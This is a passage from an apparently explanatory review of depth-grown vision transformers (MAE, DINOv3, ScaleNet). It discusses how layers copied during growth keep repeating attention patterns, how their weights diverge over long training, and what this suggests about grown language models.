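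The researchers trained all their models from scratch on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The grown models started with four layers and gained four at a time, up to 24, or 32 for a larger MAE. In the MAEs, only the encoder grew. The growth rules were gradual stacking (which copies the last four layers onto the top), MIDAS and LIDAS. Each grown model had a baseline that had all its layers from the start and trained for the same number of steps on the same number of images.

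The standard MAE run lasted 50,000 steps, and the model last grew at step 35,710. Growing the model to 24 layers used 79.6% of the baseline's compute. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output correctly labelled 63.64% of test images with gradual stacking, 61.08% with LIDAS, 59.59% with MIDAS and 60.28% with the baseline.

### An attention pattern that repeats every four layers

To compare what the layers do, the researchers measured how each patch spreads its attention over the others, using 12,419 images. Let A_qk be the share of patch q's attention that goes to patch k. The first two measures are

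distance = Σ_k A_qk · ‖p_k − p_q‖ / d_max

entropy = −Σ_k A_qk log A_qk / log N

Here p_k is the position of patch k, d_max is the longest possible distance between two patches, and N is the number of patches. Entropy is 1 when a patch attends equally to all patches and 0 when it attends to just one. The third measure, normalised mutual information, shows how much the target of attention depends on which patch is attending. It is 0 if all patches attend in the same way and 1 if each attends to a single patch that no other patch attends to.

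In the grown MAEs, all three measures followed a cycle that repeated every four layers, with dependence on the attending patch rising as distance and entropy fell. In the first layer of each group of four, attention was wide and differed little between patches. It narrowed in the second layer, became most local and most dependent on the attending patch in the third, and widened again in the fourth. The cycle appeared under all three growth rules and at both model sizes. The baselines varied from layer to layer without this regularity.

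As in the language models, a layer's place in its group of four corresponds to its ancestor among the original four layers, so the simplest explanation is again that layers inherited their roles. The evidence is weaker here in one respect, because nobody grew an MAE three layers at a time to see whether the cycle shortened. A pattern that repeats about every four layers can also arise without copying. When the researchers trained a 24-layer student, without growing it, to match a fixed DINOv3 teacher, the student's classification accuracy jumped near layers 8, 12 and 16.

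The cycle doesn't explain the better scores either. The MIDAS model had it and did slightly worse than the baseline.

### What remained after 500,000 steps

The researchers then repeated the comparison with gradual stacking over 500,000 steps. The encoder again reached 24 layers at step 35,710 and trained at full depth for the remaining 464,290 steps.

| Measure | After 50,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
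|---|---|---|
| Weights of copied groups | Last two groups clearly alike | Much less alike, overall pattern close to the baseline's |
| Four-layer attention cycle | Strong | Still present, weaker in later layers |
| Classifiers trained on middle layers | Well ahead of the baseline | Mostly level with the baseline |
| Classifier on the final layer | 63.64%, baseline 60.28% | 76.40%, baseline 75.24% |
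| Whole encoder fine-tuned | 83.77%, baseline 82.24% | 85.62%, baseline 85.71% |

The researchers compared the weights of whole groups of four layers by cosine similarity. After the short run, layers 17 to 20 and 21 to 24 were the most alike, as expected, since the last growth step copied one group to make the other. *Growing to See* presents these similarities as heat maps and describes their later drop without giving values. After 500,000 steps, attention's dependence on the attending patch still peaked near layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23, the third layer of every group.

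The training settings may explain why the copied weights diverged. At every step, the optimiser shrinks each weight matrix by a fraction equal to the learning rate times 0.05. A rough calculation from the published schedule shows that, after the last growth step, this shrinkage alone would leave about 89% of a copied weight's value at the end of the short run and about three trillionths at the end of the long run. Almost everything in the long run's final weights therefore came from updates made after growth. Since the attention cycle was still present, training must have kept renewing it.

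The baseline was trained on the same number of images but had a single region of narrow attention, around layers 8 and 9, instead of the cycle. The two models had the same 24-layer design but ended up with different arrangements, so depth, data and training task didn't determine the arrangement on their own. The grown model kept an arrangement that matched where its layers came from. This is the best evidence so far that computations can stay at their inherited positions through long training.

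The researchers pretrained each model only once, so the size of the difference could vary between seeds, although six evenly spaced peaks are unlikely to be an accident. The attention patterns, like Gong and colleagues' plots of BERT, also don't show what information a layer takes, so the layer could still attend to nearby patches but start using them for something else.

The two long-trained models respond differently to missing patches. Their accuracy on complete images differed by less than a point, but when the researchers hid half the patches at random, the grown model kept about 75% of its accuracy and the baseline about 52%. This shows that the models hadn't become the same, even where the classifiers on their layers gave similar results, though no experiment links the grown model's robustness to the attention cycle.

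### DINOv3: similar weights without the cycle

In DINOv3, the copied weights still resembled each other at the end of training. Under both MIDAS and LIDAS, the most similar groups were layers 9 to 12 and 13 to 16, the last pair to separate. But the attention had no pronounced four-layer cycle. The grown models had only one phase of narrow, local attention, around layers 3 to 6, after which attention widened with depth. The baseline had a similar phase deeper in the network, with its narrowest attention around layer 11.

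So the long-trained MAE kept the repeated attention pattern after its weights had drifted apart, while DINOv3 kept similar weights without a repeated pattern.

Under DINOv3's main growth schedule, the four-layer model trained for only 283 steps before it was copied, so it may have learned little that the copied layers could inherit. But the finished models showed the same early local phase under a different schedule, in which the four-layer model trained for 5,952 steps.

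The training method seems to matter more. When grown students learned from a fixed, already trained teacher instead of a running average of themselves, a cycle appeared, with attention narrowest near layers 6, 10, 14 and 18. The steadier target may have caused this, but other settings changed too. In ordinary DINOv3 training, the researchers skipped each layer at random 30% of the time, a common way to prevent overfitting. They didn't do this for the students with a fixed teacher or for MAE. Random skipping should discourage layers from relying on a strict sequence, so it could have removed the cycle. Training a grown DINOv3 model from scratch without skipping would test this.

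The earlier local phase isn't yet evidence for any of the three hypotheses. It comes from comparing finished 24-layer models, but the hypotheses concern where the phase was in the shallower models. MIDAS never moves layers 1 to 4, so if narrow attention first developed at layer 3 of the four-layer model, finding it at layer 3 of the 24-layer model would match the absolute-index prediction simply because of the growth rule.

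### Why late layers seem less important here

The vision results differ from those for language models, where growth from the middle made late layers more important. Skipping an early layer changed the later residual streams more in the grown vision models than in the baseline, and skipping many of the late layers changed them less. The shift was clearer in MAE than in DINOv3. After 500,000 steps, skipping the first layer still had a much larger effect in the grown MAE than in the baseline, but several other early and middle layers had become less influential.

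The growth rule can't be the main reason. Most of the MAE analysis used gradual stacking, but MAEs grown by MIDAS and LIDAS showed the same shift, and so did DINOv3 models grown by both rules.

Differences in measurement could explain part of it. In the vision study, the researchers skipped a layer while the model processed 512 images, then divided the change in each patch's stream by the stream's normal size. They left out the CLS token, so a late layer that mainly updated CLS would have looked unimportant. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* measured how skipping a layer changed what later layers added, at later tokens only, so a layer could score high on one measure and low on the other.

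Still, a second kind of measurement agrees with the first in each field. Answers read from the middle layers of grown language models were relatively poor and improved up to the last layer. In the MAE grown by gradual stacking for 50,000 steps, classifiers trained on layers 16 to 18 did nearly as well as one trained on the last layer, while the baseline's results at those layers were still improving with depth.

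The training task is a more likely explanation. A language model's last layer produces the next-token prediction, and the early readings in language models test that same prediction. An MAE's encoder instead passes its output to an eight-layer decoder, and it isn't trained to classify objects. Its late layers could be preparing for pixel reconstruction, which would not help a classifier. Measuring the reconstruction error after skipping late encoder layers would be closer to the language tests. If late layers mattered more in the grown MAE by that measure, much of the disagreement would disappear. However, DINOv3 has no such decoder, so its smaller shift in the same direction would still need an explanation.

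### ScaleNet: a doubled model with shared weights

*ScaleNet* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from DeiT-Base, a trained 12-layer image classifier, and doubled it to 24 layers by using each layer twice in a row. The two uses share weight matrices, but each has its own Norm parameters and adapters, which are small trainable networks added inside the MLP. Only the Norm parameters and adapters were trained during the 100 epochs after growth.

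ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.80% to 82.53% with 3% more parameters. Putting all the second uses on top, as a complete second stack, gave 82.23%. A 24-layer model trained from scratch for 300 epochs reached only 75.11%, which suggests the standard training recipe suited the deeper model badly.

In ScaleNet, as in other interleaved models, the second use of each layer is at its relative-depth position. ScaleNet therefore can't independently support relative depth, but comparing layers could still show whether training disturbed the arrangement. Hao and colleagues used CKA to compare the original model's layers with those of the expanded model. Before fine-tuning, similarity was generally high and fell with the distance between layers. After fine-tuning, similarity was even higher.

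For old layer 4, the best match in the expanded model would be layer 4 under the absolute-index hypothesis, layer 8 under the relative-depth hypothesis and layer 16 under the output-anchored hypothesis. Hao and colleagues describe the heat maps only in general terms and don't report the best match for each layer. When most similarities are high, small differences determine which layer matches best. The comparison therefore doesn't favour any of the three hypotheses.

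The version with a complete second stack would be a better test because it puts copies of layer 4 at positions 4 and 16. If the best match for old layer 4 moved to layer 8 during fine-tuning, neither the growth rule nor the shared weights could easily explain it.

### What similar weights can show

Weight similarity is good evidence of ancestry. In both MAE and DINOv3, the groups with the most similar weights after the standard runs were the last to separate, so someone who didn't know the growth rule could have guessed part of it from the weights.

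Weight similarity is much weaker evidence about function. In ScaleNet, the shared matrices have a similarity of exactly 1 however long training lasts, yet the adapters and the incoming stream can make the two uses of a layer do different things. Low similarity is just as inconclusive, because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the neurons of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight matrices but not the function. Attention scores depend on the product of two matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Long training probably doesn't reorder neurons like this, but the MAE result shows that weights can change greatly while a layer's attention keeps its pattern.

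The vision results make it more plausible that roles in grown language models would survive longer training, but they can't establish it. The long MAE run repeated its images about 1,600 times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times. The DINOv3 results also show that the same copying rule can leave different traces under different training methods. In their one language test, Hao and colleagues doubled Llama 3.2 1B, and its average on seven common-sense benchmarks rose from 56.69 to 57.61. They didn't compare its layers with the original's, so the test doesn't show where computations ended up.

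The attention measurements would be easy to repeat on language models. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) measured attention entropy at every layer of three open language models on 11 tasks. Entropy fell sharply in the early layers, rose and fell in the middle, then rose again before a final drop. A cycle that repeated every four layers would stand out against that profile. Researchers could look for such a cycle in the existing MIDAS and LIDAS models, then train those models at full depth for several times longer and measure again.
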